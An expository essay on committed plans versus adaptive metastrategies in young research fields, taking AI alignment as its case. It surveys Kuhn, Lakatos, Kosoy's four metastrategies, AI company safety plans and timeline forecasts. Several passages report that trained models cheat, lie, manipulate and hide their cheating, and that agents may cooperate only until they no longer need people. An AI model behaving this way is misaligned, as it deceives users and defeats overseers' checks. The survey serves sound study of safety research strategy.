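# Committed research plans and adaptive metastrategies in young research fields, with AI alignment as the main case

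## Young research fields and why AI alignment counts as one

A young research field is one whose members do not yet agree on which problems matter, which methods work or what would count as an answer. Researchers and funders in such a field have to decide how firmly to commit to one line of research. A committed plan fixes the approach at the start, in the expectation that it will outlast early disappointments. A metastrategy is a procedure for choosing, testing and replacing approaches. The choice between them comes up in many sciences, and research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is a useful current case because its research groups have published their plans, their changes of course and their accounts of what went wrong.

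Suppose five researchers have funding for three years, or fifteen person-years of work, to find out how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its users. Two think this needs a mathematical theory of deception, two would rather look inside existing systems for signs of it, and the fifth has no firm view. If all five work on the theory for three years, they give it the best chance they can but learn nothing about the other approach. If three work on the theory and two on the other approach, the theory gets nine person-years and the other gets six, and either may be too little to finish anything. They could also spend six months together on each approach and then choose, but that would use five of the fifteen person-years, and half a year may be too short to show which approach is better.

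They would most like a reliable sign, after a year or so, that one approach is working. Whether such signs exist depends a good deal on the state of the field.

### Paradigms and the period before them

The usual vocabulary for this comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses in which he used the word "paradigm". In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares: theories, values, instruments, techniques, and even metaphysical assumptions. In the narrow sense, it is a particular achievement that the community treats as a model of good research, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Such a model suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and provides a standard for judging proposed solutions. Researchers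 who have one can do what Kuhn called normal science. Like someone doing a crossword, they expect a fair chance of success and know roughly what a solution will look like.

A pre-paradigmatic field has no such agreement. Competing schools use different procedures and theories, and they spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals, which slows progress even within each school. Kuhn thought progress was still possible at this stage. Occasionally one school solves the shared problems so impressively that it draws people away from the others, and a consensus forms around its solution.

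Kuhn also held that normal science needs strong commitment from the people who do it. That claim applies to fields that already have a paradigm, and it does not settle what researchers should do before they have one. The five researchers in the example do not have a paradigm yet. They have to choose an approach and, at the same time, a standard for judging their work, which a mature field would have given them. The two camps would probably bring different standards.

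Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson describe a similar pattern from the practical side, in an essay on research into existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). They call the early problems of a field "messy, entangled, and vague", and think that much of the first work is separating the questions and clarifying the concepts. Progress then speeds up, because each good result suggests several more questions, and slows again once researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. They propose this S-shaped curve without data, and they wrote the essay partly to explain why they were founding an organisation for strategy research. Still, the curve gives a reason to treat a slow first year as weak evidence about an approach in a new field, since early progress would be slow whether the approach was good or bad.

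### Exploration and exploitation

A second pair of terms comes from the study of organisations. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) used "exploration" for searching, experimenting and trying new possibilities, and "exploitation" for refining and using what an organisation already knows. The two compete for the same people and money. An organisation that only explores collects many undeveloped ideas and becomes good at none of them, while one that only exploits may settle into a practice that works tolerably and never find a better one.

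March thought that ordinary learning favours exploitation over exploration, because the results of exploitation come sooner, are more certain and are easier to trace to their cause. Practice at an activity makes people better at it, which raises the reward for doing it again and leads to more practice. A group can therefore become so skilled at an inferior method that a better one it has not yet mastered looks worse whenever it compares the two.

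He also built a simulation in which reality consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Fifty members of an organisation start with random beliefs about these facts, and the organisation has an official set of beliefs, which starts blank. In each round, the members' beliefs move towards the official ones, and the official beliefs move towards the majority view among members who are right about more facts than the official set is. He ran the simulation 80 times for each setting, and everybody ended up in agreement, though not necessarily on the truth. The organisation ended up knowing most when it learned quickly from its members and they learned slowly from it, because it can learn only from people who differ from the official view, and there are soon none left if members conform quickly.

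This may support keeping dissent alive in a young field, but the model assumes that the organisation can identify the members whose beliefs are closer to reality. That assumption may not hold in a young field, because people who don't agree on what a correct answer looks like can't reliably tell whose beliefs are closer.

The terms also depend on who is choosing. If all five researchers devote their three years to a strange new theory, they have stopped exploring as a group, but their work is still one of the field's experiments.

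### What alignment researchers work on

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people have for them, including when a system is more capable than the people who check its work. The problem arises because developers train a very large mathematical model on examples and rewards rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions, and the model may learn something other than what they wanted. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed remedies.

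Most alignment research falls into three kinds. Researchers working on the mathematical theory of agents study what it means for a system to have goals or to accept correction, and try to prove results that would hold for any sufficiently capable system, whatever its design. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the quantities inside a trained model correspond to, and by what steps they lead to an answer. A third group trains and tests current models. Their best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. They also measure how often models cheat or deceive when given the chance.

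The boundaries are loose and people cross them. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback while at OpenAI. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

### Why the choice is hard here

Alignment researchers have no agreed test of success. A theorist might accept a proof if its assumptions hold for real systems. An interpretability researcher would want to see the mechanism that produces the good behaviour, and someone who tests models might settle for a very low rate of failure over many trials. Each has decent grounds for doubting what satisfies the others. For example, tests can miss hidden failures. According to Christiano, models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. If developers change the training and then detect less cheating, they cannot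 tell from the count alone whether they reduced the cheating or taught the model to hide it.

Today's systems also give weak feedback about future ones. The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, so all the evidence about them is indirect. Cataloguing the quirks of one language model gives quick, clear results, but they may not carry over to the next model. Research on agents in general may produce theorems that never apply to anything a company builds. Which of these is the greater danger depends on what one expects future AI to be like. Close study of present language models looks like the direct route if future AI will be a scaled-up version of them, but much of that study may have to be redone if future AI will work on different principles. March's account of feedback suggests that people will drift towards the work with quick results, whether or not it is the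 right work.

Then there is the deadline. A solution has to be ready before the systems that need it, and nobody knows when that will be.

### How far apart the forecasts are

People in the field use "timelines" to mean estimates of when AI systems of a given capability will exist. The estimates differ by decades, and some have changed a lot within a year.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August the group had changed its dates only slightly, and felt somewhat more confident because three estimation methods roughly agreed. In November the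 group's dates moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027. A company with this system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%.

The biggest reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. However, outsiders cannot check the most important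 evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the key data as proprietary.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), based on a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

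| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | As above | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050; middle half of the distribution 2039–2065 |
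| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | As above | Median 2047 |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are not directly comparable. The first is for an AI researcher inside one company, and the second is for a commercial product that can do nearly every office job at a tolerable price. The AI Futures figures also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and the panel answered half a year before METR's report. But definitions do not explain the whole gap. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, which implies very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues put at least 35% on an even more capable system before 2028.

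Neither forecast has a track record strong enough to show which is right. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. On the other side, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal usage data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles real research work far less well than benchmarks and short-timeline forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat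 below 50%, and thinks a plan is bad if it fails with either an early or a late date.

### What people commit to, and who decides

"Commitment" can refer to at least four things: a problem, an approach, a method or a single project. In the example, the group's problem is how to detect deception by an AI system. Interpretability would be one approach to it. A method within interpretability might be to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. A project would be a six-month trial of that classifier on one model. Commitment at one level leaves the levels below it open. A researcher who has spent ten years on deception and tried four approaches is firmly committed to the problem but not to any one approach. Two people can therefore argue about whether to "stick with" a line of work while one means the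 approach and the other means the method.

Researchers, organisations and funders make these choices with different things at stake. A researcher has skills that took years to acquire, an organisation has staff, shared tools and a reputation, and a funder has money it could still give to someone else. March noted that exploration and exploitation have to be balanced at the level of the individual, the organisation and the wider social system, and that what is good for one part need not be good for another. A funder that supports both a theory group and an interpretability group is exploring, even if neither group considers the other's approach.

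One party's decision also limits what the next can decide. If the five researchers' grant is for interpretability, the funder has already chosen the approach, and the group can choose only methods and projects.

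## Plans, strategies and metastrategies

Two researchers who agree on an approach may still disagree about how long to give it, what would count as failure and what to do then. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, treats these questions as a separate subject in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023). She uses "alignment strategy" for a high-level approach to the technical problem, such as value learning (building an AI system that works out what people want and acts on it) or handing alignment research over to AI. An "alignment metastrategy" is a high-level approach to arriving at a solution in time. She admits that "high-level" is partly arbitrary, since there are many layers between a general direction and a finished design.

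If the five researchers choose interpretability, they have a strategy. If they also agree to test their tools after a year on a model they have trained to deceive, and to switch to theory if the tools miss the deception, they have a simple metastrategy.

### Four metastrategies

Kosoy published her post on 31 December 2023, partly to correct her earlier criticism of "prosaic alignment", the effort to align AI built with roughly today's methods. She describes four metastrategies, two of them as procedures with loops. Three of the four depend on an "AI defence system", which would stop other people from creating dangerous AI or disable it once it existed.

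The conservative metastrategy is her favourite:

1. Stop as much work on AI capabilities as possible outside this process.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of intelligent agents until it supports alignment proposals that deserve high confidence. Ideally, leave the results that would help people build more capable AI until last.
3. Design and run tests that would do very little harm even if the theory were wrong.
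4. If the tests show problems, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, run gradually more ambitious tests in the same way, until it is safe to deploy an AI defence system.

The incrementalist metastrategy begins with capabilities instead:

1. Find an advance in AI capability, by trial and error if necessary.
2. Find a way to align the new design, preferring solutions that should also work on later ones.
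3. Check the alignment with experiments and interpretability tools.
4. If the check fails, go back to step 2.
5. If current capabilities are enough for an AI defence system, deploy one.
6. Go back to step 1.

According to Kosoy, this is more or less what the safety-conscious people at leading AI companies present as their plan.

The Butlerian metastrategy is to postpone transformative AI indefinitely. It has no loop, because there is no later stage to reach. It still needs a defence system, which people would have to build without advanced AI. Kosoy thinks this is probably much harder than solving alignment. Success would also mean giving up all the benefits of advanced AI. The idea has few advocates, and Kosoy includes it mainly to mark one end of a scale of how firmly and for how long metastrategies would hold AI back.

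The transhumanist metastrategy is to stop AI work as far as possible, develop technology that makes people substantially more intelligent, and leave the rest to those people. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit, advocates it. Kosoy thinks that enhancing adults this much would be harder than alignment, and that genetic enhancement of later generations would take too long. She also worries that enhancement could alter a person's values without anyone noticing. But enhancement research would not advance AI, so people could pursue it alongside the conservative metastrategy.

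One commenter found the classification too simple to be useful. They listed about ten research agendas that fit none of the four metastrategies neatly, and complained that Kosoy had left out political and organisational strategy and had criticised the conservative metastrategy less thoroughly than the others. The last complaint is fair, because Kosoy names one main way the conservative metastrategy, her favourite, could fail (somebody else builds dangerous AI before the theory is ready) and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments for it. The four metastrategies are probably most useful as simplified types, since few real groups would follow one exactly.

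### Three objections to the incrementalist metastrategy

Kosoy's first objection is that capability advances can leak. After step 1, a company knows how to build something more capable but does not yet know how to align it. If that knowledge spreads, less careful developers can add further advances while the company is still at step 2. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the advance secret until the round was over, or governments would have to restrain everybody else, and both are difficult. Even safety-conscious companies, she says, publish many technical details. Their employees also move to other firms, and non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce because a breach is hard to prove.

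Kosoy acknowledges that theoretical results can leak too, but answers that only some of them are dangerous and that turning them into a working system would usually take more work. This seems right for the early parts of a theory. But a nearly complete theory of intelligent agents would presumably help anyone who wanted to build such an agent, which is why her step 2 leaves the most applicable results until last.

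The second objection is that nobody knows how to do step 3. A company could decide that a model is aligned when it behaves well enough to be a profitable product, which Kosoy calls the economic criterion. A model could pass that test for years and then fail suddenly, even if capabilities grew smoothly. In her example, AI agents cooperate because people still have power over them. People gradually hand over the economy to these agents, until one day the agents no longer need to cooperate. A better check would have to detect unintended motives inside the model's reasoning. That requires interpretability tools far beyond those she knew of, and a way to confirm that the tools work.

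She thinks companies in fact use the economic criterion, patching the faults they know how to patch and then moving on to the next advance while other faults remain. If she is right, they skip step 4 and are not following the incrementalist metastrategy.

This is her most damaging objection, because the procedure's safety depends on researchers returning from step 4 to step 2, which they will never do if the check cannot detect the failures that matter. More recent evidence supports her. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach. They hope that interpretability will one day expose misaligned systems that try to look aligned, but say that the research is too young to do this yet.

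Kosoy's third objection is that progress may be unpredictable. A new kind of design could make earlier alignment techniques useless, leaving developers stuck between steps 2 and 3 for a long time, with more opportunity for leaks. An advance could also open a large gap between the most capable AI and the most capable AI that anyone can align. If the gap were big enough, a single unaligned system could gain decisive power. With a smaller gap, a leak could leave careful developers trying to catch up with careless ones. Kosoy expects such surprises, although she noted in 2023 that AI companies had met few large ones in the few years they had even nominally followed the incrementalist metastrategy.

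Shah and colleagues instead assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI might speed up the research. If approximate continuity holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions before the next one.

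That would answer much of the third objection, but it doesn't address the second. Kosoy's cooperative agents turn against people without any jump in capability. Google DeepMind's protection against that case is a second line of defence, which includes monitoring models and restricting what they can access, to prevent even a misaligned model from doing severe harm. This makes a mistaken check less harmful, at least while the controls work.

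### Caution and mathematics

Another commenter argued that the conservative metastrategy combines two separate choices, taking longer and relying mainly on mathematics. They saw no evidence for the common belief that mathematics is the safer route. Machine learning, computer science and psychology all use mathematics but rely little on proofs, and the commenter expected these fields to be more useful for alignment. Someone replied that this might only show that the fields are not mature enough to produce safe AI. The commenter agreed that how other fields work could not settle what alignment needs, but said the case for mathematics also rested on intuition.

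Whether to stop advancing AI capabilities is a separate choice from whether to favor theory or experiments. Governments could freeze AI at its present level and fund twenty years of experiments on existing models, which would be slow and cautious but involve almost no theory. A theorist whose competitors have not stopped, meanwhile, is doing mathematics in a hurry. Kosoy's objections about leaks and surprises are mainly reasons to stop advancing capabilities, and they give researchers who have already stopped little help in choosing between theory and experiments. The measurement problem is a better argument for theory, because experimenters need some reason to trust their instruments, though two decades of experiments might provide one.

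### A metastrategy can be rigid

Having a metastrategy does not necessarily make researchers more flexible than having a plan. Under the conservative metastrategy, researchers go back to theory when a test fails. They may replace one theory with another, but the procedure has no step for deciding that theory was the wrong approach. Kosoy knows that some critics doubt a mathematical theory of this kind is possible, and replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else. That is reasonable, but a serious attempt could last five years or fifty, and the procedure has no step for ending it. Researchers who adopt it therefore make a long commitment to one approach and adapt only the details.

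The incrementalist metastrategy is rigid in a different way. Its followers may use any alignment technique that works, and can drop it as soon as it stops working. But until they have a defence system, they end every successful round by looking for more capability. When a check fails, they look for another technique, and the procedure never requires them to stop building, however many checks fail.

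Asking what observation would change what a group's members do next month is more useful than asking only whether the group has a plan or a metastrategy.

### Four kinds of plan

Suppose the five researchers decide to spend all three years on their theory of deception. This is a fixed plan. A bad result may lead them to change a definition or a proof, but no result will make them switch approaches before the grant ends. This can be sensible, since slow early progress is weak evidence against an approach in a new field. But they have to choose the approach well at the start, because they don't plan to reconsider it.

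With a branching plan, they would name the observation and the response in advance. For example, they could write down ten simple cases in which everyone agrees whether a system is deceiving somebody, and decide that three of the five members will move to interpretability if the theory cannot classify at least eight correctly after twelve months. The members will find it harder to explain away a failure they defined themselves. The test is the weak point, because a sound theory might fail it after twelve months and pass after eighteen, and a poor one might pass because it was built around those ten cases.

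A third possibility is to work on a robust bottleneck, a problem that somebody must solve under many different plans. Both camps in the group need AI models whose deceptions are known for certain, the theorists to check their predictions and the interpretability researchers to check their tools. The group can start building a collection of such models before it has settled which camp is right. The researcher John Wentworth directs his alignment work at such bottlenecks.

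The plan is attractive because evidence that favours one camp over the other would not change next month's work on the collection. The researchers should, however, respond to evidence that the bottleneck is not really a bottleneck. For example, models trained to deceive in a laboratory might work quite differently inside from models that learn to deceive on their own. In that case neither camp could rely on the collection, and the group should stop adding to it.

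Finally, the group can postpone the choice. Its members might say they will decide when they know more, without saying what they need to know or trying to find it out. No observation will then change next month's work, so in this respect they are no more adaptive than people with a fixed plan, and they also lose the benefit of concentrating on one approach. Waiting is adaptive if someone is watching for a particular sign and the group has agreed what to do when it appears.

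### The call for published plans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leader of MIRI, wanted AI companies to put their plans in writing. Their colleague Rob wrote up the request in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. They praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, although they disagreed with the approach, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. A plan could be "a branching one" if the company expected to resolve some crucial uncertainties later.

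Although MIRI did not expect events to follow any plan, it wanted projects to have one, mainly because writing a plan requires them to state their crucial assumptions in one place. People can then notice when two assumptions conflict and, when new information undermines one, work out what else has to change. Publishing the plans would also let the rest of the field criticise them, and companies might compete to have the most reasonable one. MIRI accepted that a company might have to leave out details, for instance to avoid giving away ideas about building more capable AI.

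The post's example of an inadequate approach is a company that intends to work out how to build AGI and expects things to go well because it will be especially careful once it has built it. The company has only postponed its decisions about safety, and hasn't said what it would need to see to act differently before then.

Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, public or secret. Soares guessed that individual employees had different plans, or parts of plans, that their organisation had not agreed on. He thought such a company should choose a plan immediately, perhaps with some conditional paths, and write down its main strategic disagreements. MIRI had not checked these impressions with the companies and said they could be wrong. One commenter would have been very surprised if the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed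 document. The agreed document matters most for Soares's purposes, because colleagues who have not written down their disagreements may interpret the same result in opposite ways and all carry on as before.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is less committed to particular plans. It adopts the saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and describes the company's current research plans as short-term bets that the company is ready to change. It argues that researchers cannot work out by thought alone which safety problems will arise or which methods will work, so they have to keep experimenting on real systems.

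The document is more definite about Anthropic's overall role. The company did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it prepared for three scenarios.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps move effort towards helping policymakers with the wider social effects of AI |
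| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work, and "sound the alarm" so that institutions act to prevent such systems |

The existing techniques Anthropic had in mind were reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which an AI model guided by written principles supplies much of the feedback. In the easier intermediate cases, Anthropic expected to make progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. In the harder ones, it considered interpretability the most promising approach. If the problem was nearly insoluble, the company might call for a halt to AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

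This resembles a branching plan with vague conditions. Anthropic wrote that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of the pessimistic scenario, but did not say how many failures would be enough, over what period, or who would decide. It also promised to change direction if other work looked more promising, but did not say what evidence would show this. It came closest to setting a threshold when it said it intended to publish commitments about when it would develop more capable models, but those would govern what it builds rather than which safety research it does.

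A harder problem with the branches, which Anthropic itself pointed out, is that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A future model that passes even very hard tests may be safe, or it may be behaving well only to pass them. Anthropic thought that interpretability could distinguish these cases only with great difficulty, and that other methods could hardly ever do so. The company might therefore be unable to make the observation it would most like to use to choose a branch.

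The company dealt with this in two ways. By default, its staff should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had sufficient evidence that they were not. It also kept a portfolio of several lines of research running at once, so that something useful would be under way in each scenario. A portfolio makes the missing thresholds less serious, because the company can start work before it identifies the scenario. But it still has to decide how much money each line gets, and good results from one technique could be a reason either to fund it more or to start looking for hidden failures.

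Vague conditions also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has kept to its plan. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic, argues that its leaders have publicly expressed strong optimism about controlling AI, despite the company's promise to act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true. The leaders could reply that they have seen enough encouraging evidence since 2023. There is no published standard for "sufficient evidence", so neither side can point to a test that the company has passed or failed.

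### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper comes closer to what MIRI asked for. Shah and colleagues set out five assumptions about how AI will develop, give the evidence for each, and explain how the assumptions affect their research. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 but are very uncertain about the date, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could implement quickly whenever necessary. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit current methods of building AI. They also think slower research, including the mathematical theory of agents, deserves investment, although it may not be ready in time.

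Shah and colleagues also assume that developers will continue to build the leading AI systems within the current paradigm. They describe this paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. They consider two ways this assumption could be wrong. If progress within the paradigm stops before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will matter less, but there will also be less danger. If a different paradigm takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

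This is a real branching condition, because it specifies a kind of evidence that would overturn the plan. But it is unlikely to change anyone's work next month, because the definition of the paradigm covers a great deal of innovation and a rival would probably need years to become competitive. Researchers would need narrower conditions for ordinary decisions about which safety technique to drop.

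For each risk, the paper either proposes research now or deliberately defers it until there is more evidence about the capability that would cause the risk. One deferred risk is goal drift, in which a system's goals change after training because it learns so much while running. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged that AI systems were not nearly good enough at this kind of learning for the risk to be pressing, and said that researchers should keep monitoring the ability. They did not say how good systems would have to become before the research should start. Deferring it also depends on continuous progress, since a sudden jump in the ability could bring the danger before anyone had prepared for it.

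Plans of this kind can still leave the central problem unsolved. Herd read the answers to another researcher's request for plans in case advanced AI arrives soon. He reports in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that he found fairly complete plans for interpretability and for control, which means preventing harm from AI that may be misaligned. He thought both only support alignment, and he still saw a need for plans that would end with an aligned AGI.

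Google DeepMind's next published plan put more weight on control. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a road map in which the company acknowledges that alignment may never be fully solved and treats its AI agents as possible rogue insiders. This looks more like a change of emphasis within the existing plan than a move to a new branch, although Fortune calls it a pivot away from the field's usual focus on alignment. The 2025 paper had already proposed treating a model as an untrusted insider, as its second line of defence, and the new road map keeps alignment as one component of safety.

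## Reasons to commit to one research programme

The companies' plans leave plenty of room to drop a technique that disappoints. But there is a serious argument that some researchers should refuse to do this, at least for several years:

1. Deep results usually take years of work, because each one builds on earlier ones.
2. A new approach performs badly at first, whether or not it is sound.
3. Researchers who leave at the first failure therefore never learn whether the approach was sound.
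4. So if a field wants to know whether a difficult approach works, some of its members have to stay with it through early failures.

The case for commitment depends largely on how cumulative the work is. Suppose an approach needs five years to produce a usable result. In twelve years, a researcher who switches every two years starts six approaches and finishes none, while a colleague who gives each approach five years finishes two. If approaches needed only eighteen months, the researcher who switches would get six results and the colleague two. In a new field, nobody has finished an approach yet, so researchers can only guess how long one takes.

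Schindler's *Normal Science* recounts that Newton's theory at first did not fit the Moon's orbit, and some scientists proposed changing the law of gravitation. A solution that kept the law arrived in 1750, about 60 years after Newton had published it, so scientists who had given up on the law after ten or even fifty years would have been wrong. However, Mercury's orbit did not fit either, and from 1859 astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet that would explain it. They never found one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers were patient in both cases, but being patient did not help them tell whether Newton's law could explain the orbit.

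The argument also does not show which approach deserves this treatment. Someone designing a perpetual-motion machine could make the same argument. It needs the further premise that the approach had a reasonable chance at the start, and early results cannot establish this if good and bad approaches both begin badly.

### Kuhn's defence of dogma

Kuhn argued for commitment in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a paper he gave in Oxford in 1961 and published in 1963. According to Rasner's *On anomalies and scientific revolutions* (2025), Kuhn held that mature sciences need to train their members to adhere strongly to the foundations of their paradigm. He thought that detailed work on settled foundations shows where a theory fails. People with firm expectations are also more likely to notice when something violates them.

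In a 1965 debate with the philosopher Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn argued that when a scientist in a mature field fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist and keep the theory. They begin to blame the theory only in special circumstances, for instance after the most brilliant people in the field have failed repeatedly. His argument appears in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave.

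Popper replied that a scientist of this kind "has been badly taught", and that such training would endanger science and even civilisation. Schindler thinks that Popper misread Kuhn, who never called normal science dogmatic in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. On Schindler's reading, scientists have good reason to keep a paradigm as long as the evidence supports it well and nobody has a better one. Keeping it is also practical, because every paradigm has faults, and scientists who tolerated none would have to abandon each paradigm before they had explored what it could explain.

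This is a convincing defence of the Newtonians, who already had a theory that worked remarkably well. Alignment researchers have no approach with a comparable record. They also don't agree on what counts as solving a puzzle, and Kuhn thought a field needs such agreement before it can blame a failure on the researcher. If the five researchers' theory of deception misclassifies a system, they cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or they applied it incorrectly.

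### Lakatos and the missing deadline

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when persistence is reasonable. He thought that scientists should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. Newton's laws were a hard core. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and changed an assumption in the belt, the number of planets. This led them to discover Neptune in 1846.

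Lakatos called a programme progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if its members only adjust the belt to accommodate facts that others have found. The five researchers' hard core might be that one mathematical definition covers deception in every kind of system. Suppose their first definition classifies a poker-playing system as deceptive, and they revise it. If the revised definition also identifies deceptive behaviour in a negotiating system that nobody had examined, the programme is progressive. If the revision only makes an exception for poker, and the next one makes an exception for bridge, the programme is degenerating.

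Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and a friend of Lakatos, objected that these standards have no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, as the theory that the Earth moves did after many centuries. If it is reasonable to wait for a recovery, it is hard to see why waiting a little longer should ever become unreasonable, so the standards don't rule out anything researchers might choose to do.

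Lakatos accepted that he could not set a deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes and was not telling scientists what to do next. People may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, but they must admit how badly it is doing and how risky staying is. Journals may decline to publish their papers, and foundations may decline to fund their work.

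I think Feyerabend is right on the narrow point that Lakatos doesn't tell a researcher whether to leave a programme this year. But Lakatos's demand for honesty still requires researchers to say in advance what they expect to achieve and then report what happened, which helps other people decide whether to join or fund them.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems overall, but could reasonably pursue another without accepting it if it was solving problems faster, even if its total was still small.

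This removes one reason for Kuhn's dogma, since people can work hard on an approach for ten years while thinking it will probably fail. But the difficulty with early results remains. An approach that starts slowly has a low rate of progress as well as a low total, so people who followed Laudan's rule would leave it in the years when, by the argument for commitment, they should stay.

### Wentworth's plan

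John Wentworth has kept an unusually good record of a long commitment in alignment research. Near the end of each year from 2021 to 2025, he published his research plan or an update to it, including what had gone wrong. He now works with David Lorell.

In the 2021 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth argued that researchers were still "fundamentally confused" about agency, meaning what it is for a physical system to have goals and act on them. They did not know, for example, whether a bacterium has goals, or how to tell that one agent is trying to help another. He planned to resolve these confusions first and then aim for "ambitious value learning". He gave this plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate was that AGI would arrive in only 10 to 15 years.

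Progress on the theory of agency had been slow until then, especially at MIRI. Wentworth thought MIRI had asked slightly the wrong questions because it wanted to design an AI with particular properties rather than understand agents in general. For example, MIRI modelled agents that copy themselves as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth would have started with something like a bacterium, because a theory of copying could then grow into a theory of evolution and researchers could compare it with real organisms. He expected the more general theory to be easier to find because there was much more data to draw on.

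*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) responds to people who would rather build things and fix what breaks. It uses the example of engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible, and argues that they would do better to study materials and the strength of beams than to put up a series of slightly taller buildings. The analogy is fair up to a point, but the knowledge those engineers lacked is easier to identify now that it has been discovered.

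| Part of the plan | 2021 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Understand agency, beginning with abstraction | Unchanged through 2025 |
| Alignment target | Human values | From 2022, whichever good target an AI's own concepts can express |
| Interpretability | A useful early application of the theory | From 2023, part of the main route: find a target among the AI's concepts and redirect the AI towards it |
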